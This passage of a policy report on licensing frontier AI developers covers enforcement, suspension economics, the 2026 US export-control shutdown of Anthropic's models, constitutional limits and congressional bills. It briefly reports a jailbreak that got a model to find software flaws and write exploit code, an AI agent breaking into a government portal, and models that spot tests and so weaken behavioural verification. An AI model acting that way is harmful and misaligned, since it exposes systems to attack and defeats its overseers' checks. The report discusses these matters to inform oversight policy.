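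Emergency orders are separate from the enforcement ladder because they depend on danger, whether or not the developer is at fault. Someone may find an easy way to make a model help with a biological attack even though its developer has obeyed every licence condition. The authority has to be able to stop access to the model that day and hold the hearing afterwards. To prevent abuse, the order could lapse after 14 days unless a tribunal confirms it.

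### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

The licence of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio allowed no leakage through the metal boundary that holds the coolant, and required the operator to shut the reactor down if any occurred. In August 2001 the NRC warned that nozzles in the lids of similar reactors could crack, and wanted the most susceptible plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the operator, asked to delay its inspection until the next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to close the reactor by 31 December, but didn't issue it and accepted a shutdown on 16 February 2002.

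In March workers found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a cavity more than six inches deep in the steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held the coolant in.

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost. The NRC had also informally demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before it would act. In 2005 it fined the company $5.45 million, its largest fine up to then, and in January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC. The reactor's two-year shutdown had cost about $600 million.

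The condition was very clear, but enforcement failed because nobody could prove a leak without the inspection that the company wanted to postpone. If the licence had required an inspection by a fixed date and a shutdown if none took place, missing the inspection would itself have been a breach.

### SpaceX, 2023–2024

SpaceX's licence for launches from Cape Canaveral required it to follow a communications plan, which named its control room and included a readiness check of the launch team two hours before liftoff. In May 2023 the company asked to change the plan. According to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Civil Penalty* (2024), the agency told SpaceX on 15 and 16 June that it would not approve the change before a launch on 18 June. SpaceX launched anyway, from a new control room and without the check.

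SpaceX did much the same the next month. Another licence, for the Kennedy Space Center, required SpaceX to follow a site plan showing where it stored rocket propellant. A second FAA *Notice of Proposed Civil Penalty* (2024) describes how the agency refused on 26 July to approve a new propellant farm in time for a launch on 28 July, and how SpaceX used the farm anyway.

On 17 September 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed penalties of $633,009, comprising $175,000 for each of the two breaches in June and $283,009 for the one in July. The July penalty was the legal maximum for a single violation, roughly 0.4% of the price of about $67 million that SpaceX then advertised for a Falcon 9 launch. The FAA proposed the penalties 15 months after the first launch. *Calculating Risk* (2025), a memo by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, still counted the $633,009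 as a potential liability in January 2025.

In its defence, SpaceX said it had told the FAA about the changes in advance, and that the agency took 110 days to approve the new control room without asking for more information, according to Payload's *SpaceX vs. FAA*. SpaceX also said that nothing explicitly required a check at two hours. During the July countdown, the FAA sent a letter about the propellant farm. SpaceX said that FAA leaders then joined a call and "did not direct SpaceX to stand down", as quoted in Space Explored's *SpaceX claims the FAA did not stop it from breaking regulations* (2024).

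The FAA could easily prove the breaches, because it only had to compare dates and places with the licence. But its fines didn't change what SpaceX did. Reuters' *FAA seeks to fine SpaceX $633,000 over 2023 launch requirements* (2024) mentions a $175,000 penalty that the agency proposed in February 2023, four months before the June launch. Suspending the licence over a control room that the FAA later approved would have looked excessive, and 110 days was too long to wait. An AI authority that was equally slow to decide on a minor update would soon face the same defiance, and the developer would have some public sympathy.

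### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's permits depended on its vehicles being safe for public roads, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend the permits if the company misrepresented safety information. The department said that Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop, and that officials had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play all of it, but that connection problems had probably interrupted it and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

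On 24 October, 22 days after the accident, the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver. It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place. The financial penalties, about $2.1 million in total, came much later: $112,500 from the California Public Utilities Commission in June 2024, $1.5 million from the federal road safety agency that September, and a $500,000 criminal fine in November for a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

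The suspension worked in that it took the cars off the road until Cruise could show they were safe, which it never did. It was probably not the only reason for the company's end, since Cruise was already losing a great deal of money. The department could act quickly because it didn't have to prove exactly what the software had done wrong, but it depended on another agency to tell it what had happened.

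### Late trials after accelerated drug approval

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence that they will probably help patients, such as shrinking tumours. In return, the manufacturer must carry out further trials to confirm the benefit. If the trials fail or the manufacturer doesn't pursue them diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

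The health department's inspector general examined the results in September 2022. Of 278 applications approved this way, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. One trial was nearly 12 years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

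Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long it could take to withdraw a drug's approval. The FDA approved it in February 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in October 2020, and the FDA did so in April 2023.

The manufacturers were already earning money from the drugs, so they gained little by finishing the confirmatory trials quickly. The FDA's main sanction, withdrawing approval, would have taken medicines from seriously ill patients, some of whom had no alternative, so officials were reluctant to use it. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, made companies report progress every six months and simplified withdrawal. An AI authority should be similarly wary of allowing a model's release on a promise of later safety tests, because developers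 have more reason to provide the evidence while they still need permission.

### Why suspension can deter when a fine does not

A calculation with invented figures shows the problem with small fines. Suppose a developer can earn $50 million a week by releasing a model immediately instead of waiting four weeks for consent. The fine is $1 million a day, and the authority has a 50% chance of discovering the breach at the end of the four weeks.

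gain from early release = 4 × $50 million = $200 million

expected fine = 0.5 × 28 × $1 million = $14 million

The developer makes a net profit of $186 million on average. Better inspection wouldn't remove that profit, because even certain detection would raise the expected fine to only $28 million. At a 50% chance of detection, the daily fine would have to exceed $14.3 million to remove it.

Now suppose that the authority suspends the model for 12 weeks whenever it discovers such a breach:

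expected loss = 0.5 × 12 × $50 million = $300 million

The developer now loses $100 million on average by releasing early. The suspension also adjusts itself to the value of the model. If the model earned $500 million a week, the expected fine would still be $14 million, while the expected loss from suspension would rise to $3 billion, against a gain of $2 billion. The authority doesn't need to know what the model earns. It needs only a suspension long enough to satisfy this condition:

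weeks of suspension > weeks gained ÷ chance of detection

In this example, a suspension would have to last more than eight weeks to deter a breach. If the chance of detection were only 10%, it would have to last more than 40 weeks, which could be longer than the model's commercial life, so suspension still depends on good inspection. Suspension must also cover internal use, or the developer could keep using the model for research while customers waited. It may not deter a company that expects a few weeks' lead to be worth more than any later loss of sales.

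A fine set as a share of revenue would also grow with the company, although it might take years to collect. Publicity can add to a fine's effect, but the authority has to provide it. Ryan reported in September 2026 that Boeing had paid a fine for production and safety violations on its 737 without any announcement (*Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, 2026). Boeing takes in more than $3.1 million every hour, so a quiet payment is unlikely to have troubled its managers.

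### Whether anyone would revoke a major licence

Critics can fairly object that no government would revoke the licence of a leading AI developer. Hospitals, banks and the government itself would lose a service they use every day, and rivals abroad would gain. The company's managers would know this, so the threat of revocation wouldn't deter them.

The record of other regulators supports the objection. At Davis-Besse, the NRC drafted an order but then settled for a compromise. In 2025, SpaceX's Starship rocket exploded twice in three months over busy airspace. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) describes a jet with 283 passengers that ran low on fuel and flew through a debris zone to reach an airport. The law allows the government to suspend or revoke a launch licence when necessary to protect the public, but neither the FAA nor the transport secretary tried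 to do so. The US government is also an important SpaceX customer.

The authority rarely needs to stop a whole company. After a Starship booster failed during its return in May 2026, the FAA required an investigation before Starship could fly again, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). SpaceX kept launching Falcon 9 rockets in June. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX's next test flight* (2026) reports that the agency closed the review on 13 July, 52 days after the flight. California likewise let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers. Officials can impose limited stops like these without causing a political crisis, so companies have more reason to expect them.

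An AI authority could do the same if the law let it suspend permissions separately, such as one for each model and one for large training runs. It could then withdraw a single model and let customers return to an older one. But a milder suspension also costs the developer less. If customers who moved to the older model still brought in 80% of the revenue, the 12-week suspension in the example would cost $10 million a week, and the expected loss would fall from $300 million to $60 million, making early release profitable again.

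The authority can restore much of the deterrent by freezing the developer's new work. Blocking new releases and large training runs for 12 weeks lets hospitals and banks keep the models they already use, while the developer's rivals catch up. If each week of delay to the next model also cost $50 million, the expected loss would be back to $300 million. If the current model were itself dangerous, the authority would have to withdraw it and accept the disruption. For most breaches, though, a freeze is the sanction that a developer should fear most and that officials would be least reluctant to impose.

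## Licensing without a statute: US control of AI releases in 2026

A government can stop a leading AI developer faster than sceptics of licence revocation might expect. On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide because of a letter from the US Commerce Department. Congress had passed no law requiring a licence to release an AI model, and President Trump had signed an order ten days earlier that disclaimed any such requirement.

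### From the June order to the August framework

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Largely in response, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer that joined the framework would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government.

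The administration had considered stronger oversight. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft in May allowed the government 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. Nothing in the signed order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

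This disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing laws. The order therefore created no licence, but it left the Commerce Department free to use export law.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for public use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way round the safeguards, for Fable 5. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

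The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users something close to a cyber weapon, and that officials imposed controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor, and says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

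On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on its Fable 5. That day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. The government had asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners and knew who they were. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. OpenAI received the administration's approval for a broad launch on 8 July.

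In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. In September the White House published some commitments in an accord with developers. The main source for the framework and the July go-ahead is the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which relies on press reports for both.

### How an export rule can take a model off the market

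The Commerce Department can privately inform a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular product. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Commerce had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that nobody had used one so broadly before the Anthropic directive.

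American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The June letter covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A foreign engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore needed a licence, as did a customer in Delhi.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and it faced criminal and civil penalties for a mistake. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The only safe way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not mention. A developer that already verified nationality could have kept its American customers, and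 Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need such checks in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers. The objection holds for published weights, but a model that runs only on its developer's servers has a very effective chokepoint, as the speed of the shutdown showed.

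It is much less clear whether Commerce had the legal power to do this. The letter relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these provisions against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

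The other difficulty is that Fable 5's users receive answers to their questions, but not its weights or source code. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to argue that access to a model amounts to release, since a foreign rival could copy the model's abilities through distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed export rule does not cover the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can, with great effort, recover the source code from it.

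Rozenshtein is more sympathetic, calling the legal framework "facially plausible". The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might fit that definition. This argument supports blocking those particular answers, but to justify blocking all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers.

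### Anthropic's undertakings as licence conditions

According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane quotes the letter's final paragraph, in which Commerce reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments".

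These undertakings resembled licence conditions, since Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breached them. Legally they were not conditions, because Commerce had withdrawn the requirement and there was no licence to attach them to. They also made very poor conditions, because the published wording has no dates, no standard of success and no duty to keep records. A company with hundreds of millions of users probably sees some malicious activity every hour, so the third undertaking could require constant reports or almost none, depending on who interprets it. Commerce alone would decide whether Anthropic had complied, and its only stated sanction was to reimpose the requirement, which had already shut down both models worldwide.

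Anthropic's steps before 30 June worked more like a condition for obtaining a licence, with a specific and measurable result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

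The safety benefit of this is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, an attacker whom Fable 5 refused could have used one of those instead. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government has not published evidence to the contrary, so outsiders cannot tell whether the condition was necessary.

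### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the government now controls what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. It thinks the government's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. In its view, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Lutnick's words support the Center's argument. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

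From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic faced an actual licence requirement under an export statute, even if Commerce misread it. OpenAI, by contrast, would have broken no known law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone, so "de facto licensing" describes its position better. The evidence of pressure on OpenAI is good but not conclusive. Sam Altman said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. But OpenAI also described the limited preview as a short-term step and the best route to a wider release.

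The Center for American Progress is most worried about favouritism. A president could secretly give his own party early access before an election, or hold back one company's model while a competitor's goes on sale. There were grounds for suspicion in June. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted in bad faith, and the Center allows that the controls may have been legitimate. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a decision is fair or vindictive.

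Defenders of the government have a reasonable case too. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's commentary, sets out the argument that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is just the kind of capability they exist to govern. A serious jailbreak also calls for speed. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of American legal limits on AI regulation, explain how long an ordinary federal rule takes. White House review of a significant draft can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final text up to 90 more:

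90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days

That is eight months without counting the time to write the rule. No government could wait that long while attackers used a jailbreak.

Secrecy makes sense for the details of a working jailbreak and the questions in a hacking test, but not for the framework's rules, the decision procedure or a company's undertakings. Export law itself offers a more open method. Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce knew which technical features worried it, it could publish a control in a temporary category of its export list, so that every developer could see the threshold.

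### Prior restraint of speech

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, whereas most laws on speech punish it afterwards. American courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a district court did stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material.

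Courts are more tolerant of licensing systems that regulate speech through a fixed procedure. Mark and Scher list four safeguards such a system must have: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The June letter would do badly on this test because it set no standard for getting a licence and no deadline for a decision, and Anthropic had to apply for permission before the government had explained its case.

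The test matters only if releasing a model counts as speech, and lawyers disagree about that. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, because they instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn another person's ideas. They think it probably does protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. Among the scholars they cite, Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, while Eugene Volokh stresses the rights of the people who read them. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. If Mark and Scher are right, a licensing authority would have the most freedom to restrict the publication of weights, which it could not recall once they were published.

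The purpose of a restriction also matters. American courts have often upheld limits aimed at what software does, provided they are substantially related to an important public interest. A rule against models that escape their test environments would be such a limit. A rule against explaining how to make a pathogen is aimed at a subject, so the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

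Mark and Scher believe a well-drafted rule could pass even this stricter test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher concede that some judges may find the danger of losing control of an AI model too abstract. The government has better evidence now than when they wrote in 2025, because several developers' models have since broken into real systems. Even so, a court could hardly call the June controls narrowly tailored, since they stopped people from using Fable 5 for essays and legal research as well as for hacking.

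### Unconstitutional conditions

The government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even a benefit it could refuse altogether. Some of the most relevant cases concern building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a couple replace their beach house only if the public could walk across their land. The commission said a larger house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court struck down the condition because a path along the beach did nothing for that view. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the court added that a condition must be roughly proportionate to the harm the project would cause.

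These rules resemble the English planning tests of relevance and reasonableness, but an American applicant can enforce them as constitutional rights. Clearing a model only if it stopped criticising the president would almost certainly be unconstitutional. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine officials making such demands in secret, and points to an earlier executive order against "woke AI". That order covers what federal agencies buy, and a government has more freedom to choose its own tools than to restrict what others use.

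Demands for resources are a harder case. On 30 June, Anthropic promised staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It presented its commitments as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals, and computing power is not among the three undertakings in Lutnick's letter. If an authority had required the computing power, the requirement would be easy to connect with the dangers of the licensee's model if it were for testing that model, but not if it were for unrelated government projects.

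Lawyers could dispute whether *Nollan* and *Dolan* apply here, because both cases protect landowners from having to surrender property and the Supreme Court has been reluctant to extend their tests beyond land use. A developer might therefore have a strong constitutional defence against a condition on its model's speech but a weak one against a demand for its chips. The licensing statute should forbid both kinds of condition.

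### Delegated power

Congress can give an agency power to make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has accepted very general principles, so a law that told an authority to prevent defined severe harms would probably meet this test. The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle to licensing under old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a general approval system for AI, and conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law.

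The June letter is a closer case because it covered one company's models for 18 days. The government could argue that the letter was an ordinary national security decision and that Congress had expressly allowed interim controls on emerging technology. A challenger could reply that the same reading would let Commerce control foreign access to almost any American cloud software. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, though they may give it some weight if the agency has been consistent. Commerce's three advisory opinions supported the opposite reading. The challenger seems to have the better argument against a ban on all foreign access, but a control on the weights alone would be much easier to defend.

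### Limits on a licensing authority

Five limits would meet most of these objections while still allowing the government to act within hours.

| Limit | US practice in summer 2026 | What a statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | A classified threshold and an unpublished framework | Public thresholds for harm, with secret test questions |
| Reasons | A general reference to foreign military intelligence | Full reasons for the developer, and a public summary without the jailbreak |
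| Deadlines | None for lifting the June controls | An emergency order that lapses after 14 days unless a tribunal confirms it |
| Appeal | A customer's lawsuit that ended without a ruling | A hearing within days, open to affected customers |
| Relevant conditions | Undertakings whose detailed terms are secret | A published list of conditions, each tied to preventing severe harm |

With a 14-day limit, the June controls would have lapsed on 26 June unless the government had persuaded a tribunal to keep them. The government would have had two weeks to test the jailbreak and compare Fable 5 with other models, which is roughly how long it and Anthropic actually took to review the evidence.

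The criteria need a faster procedure than ordinary rulemaking, or they will be out of date by the time they appear. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt an AI agency from the White House review, and note that existing law allows shortcuts for military matters and emergencies. An exemption from public comment is riskier, because comments are one of the few ways outsiders can discover that a rule favours a particular company. It would be safer to let an urgent rule take effect at once and invite comments afterwards.

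A right of appeal is the hardest limit to make effective. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a challenger must argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada and a product built on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond the export statute. Anthropic restored access eight days later, and Legion dropped the case.

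The government can repeatedly avoid an unfavourable ruling in this way, because federal courts generally won't decide a dispute that has ended. In one case, while a company's appeal was pending, the State Department dropped its policy of refusing the company's applications for licences to export defence products. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and set aside the lower court's judgment. Courts make an exception for short-lived wrongs that are likely to recur, but a company can't count on it.

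An early hearing would reduce this problem, since a judge could rule while the order was still in force. The judge could read classified evidence in private, as American judges already do in some national security cases. Congress could also let companies claim compensation for an unlawful order. Officials couldn't end such a case by lifting the order, because the claim for money would survive.

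## The licensing bills before the US Congress

Congress could replace the improvised controls of summer 2026 with a law that specifies who needs approval and on what terms. On 3 December Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a full-on licensing regime" in *The strongest AI bills yet* and count MONITOR among three serious bills on frontier AI. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy.

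None of the bills is close to becoming law. Every unfinished bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a month after Schiff introduced his. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. They will also need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing in his order of June 2026.

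The table also covers the first version of FRONTIER, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Bill | Status on 5 December 2026 | What needs permission | Who checks | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval or block a model |
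| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No licence as such, but models need government tests before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside companies | Block a release, order an emergency halt, impose civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July | Working as a verifier | Licensed verifiers, and auditors whom developers hire | Use an emergency authority, revoke a verifier's licence |
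| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan's version, without a Republican sponsor | Working as a verifier | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model |
| Superintelligence bans | Senator Bernie Sanders' bill, unveiled on 23 September, and H.R. 10538 in the House | Advanced AI work, under H.R. 10538 | A new Cabinet-level department, under Sanders' bill | Enforce a permanent ban |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted | Deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | The Energy Department | Fine a developer at least $1 million a day |

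### What would be unlawful without approval

Under MONITOR, a developer would break the law by releasing an advanced model without approval, even if the model turned out to be harmless. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework had no such ban. MONITOR would also create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, while independent verification organisations would do the testing.

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But a statute would change the legal position a good deal. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June although no known law required it to, and under MONITOR a full launch without approval would have been illegal. Developers could also no longer argue, as lawyers did about the June letter to Anthropic, that Commerce had stretched an export law to cover something Congress never mentioned.

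If MONITOR applies only at release, it would not cover a model that a developer uses internally, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and argues that only legislation could make every company accept them. Such monitors could watch internal use, but only if they were in place before the developer applied to release anything. The duty to admit them should therefore apply to the company from the start and not depend on an application for a particular model.

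The SAFE draft would regulate more of what happens inside the company. Government evaluators would test models before internal or external deployment, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, although MONITOR contains the clearest licence. The two bills differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under MONITOR an unapproved model stays off the market, whereas under SAFE the Commerce Secretary must act to block a release. SAFE's standards and tests would still apply, but a Secretary who was busy, or afraid of a fight with a popular company, could let a doubtful model through by not acting.

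The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would prohibit developers from deploying a model above the threshold unless they took part in an Energy Department evaluation programme and supplied the information officials requested. This condition is weak because the bill, as drafted, doesn't require the model to pass the evaluation, so a developer could lawfully release a model that had alarming results.

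The fine may not stop a developer from skipping the programme either. The model in the earlier example earns $50 million a week, or about $7.1 million a day. If its developer paid the minimum fine of $1 million a day, it would keep about $6.1 million a day, even if it were certain to be caught. The bill sets no maximum fine, but a developer would probably plan around the minimum.

According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, based their case on extreme dangers and saw that focus as a strength of the bill, while the White House warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and help China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not endorse the bill. He had urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, which is a much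 lighter duty.

Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Sanders' bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The House bill with the same aim, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would require permits for advanced AI work. The department could attach safety duties to work short of superintelligence, but no safety case, however good, would entitle a company to go further.

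### Licensing the verifiers

FRONTIER does create a licence, but the verifiers would hold it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version in July with five cosponsors, including Trahan, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into tiers by training compute, revenue and spending:

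- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It owes transparency and incident reports.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Licensed verifiers assess whether it has reduced catastrophic risk enough.

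The bill counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, so a company can't get under the thresholds by splitting into subsidiaries. Supporters say the tiers protect small companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, quotes a backer who says the tiers let smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

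A developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A company that spent $20 billion on a model and kept it for internal research, with almost no sales, would stay in the lowest tier. It would not need a safety framework or an assessment, even if it had the most capable model in the country. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test.

To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would name the benchmarks and methods the verifier will use, explain how it will keep them current and get faults corrected, and list its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The licensee would write the arrangements and the regulator would judge them, much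 as in the British nuclear model, except that the licensee here is the inspector.

The grounds for losing the licence are unusually strict. The Under Secretary's rules must require revocation if the verifier's plan was materially misleading, if the verifier departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if a change compromises the verifier's independence. A verifier would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. For example, a verifier that relied entirely on behavioural tests might lose its licence once models routinely identified interactions as possible tests.

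A verifier would normally lose its licence, too, if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This gives verifiers a good reason to document the faults they find. It could also encourage them to list every conceivable fault in case one later causes an accident, which would make it hard for the developer's engineers to tell which recommendations matter.

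Revocation will also be hard to use if only two or three verifiers can do the work. The Under Secretary would be reluctant to close one of them and leave several developers without an assessor. Suspending a verifier from one kind of assessment, such as biological weapons, would be a more believable threat.

### Checking the conditions

Government evaluators working inside companies, as SAFE proposes, could best see what a developer does between releases. Verifiers could do nearly as well if the law gave them the same access. The quality of the standard they applied would limit how useful either group's work could be.

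The July version of FRONTIER has a weak one. It counts catastrophic risk as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage:

expected damage = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

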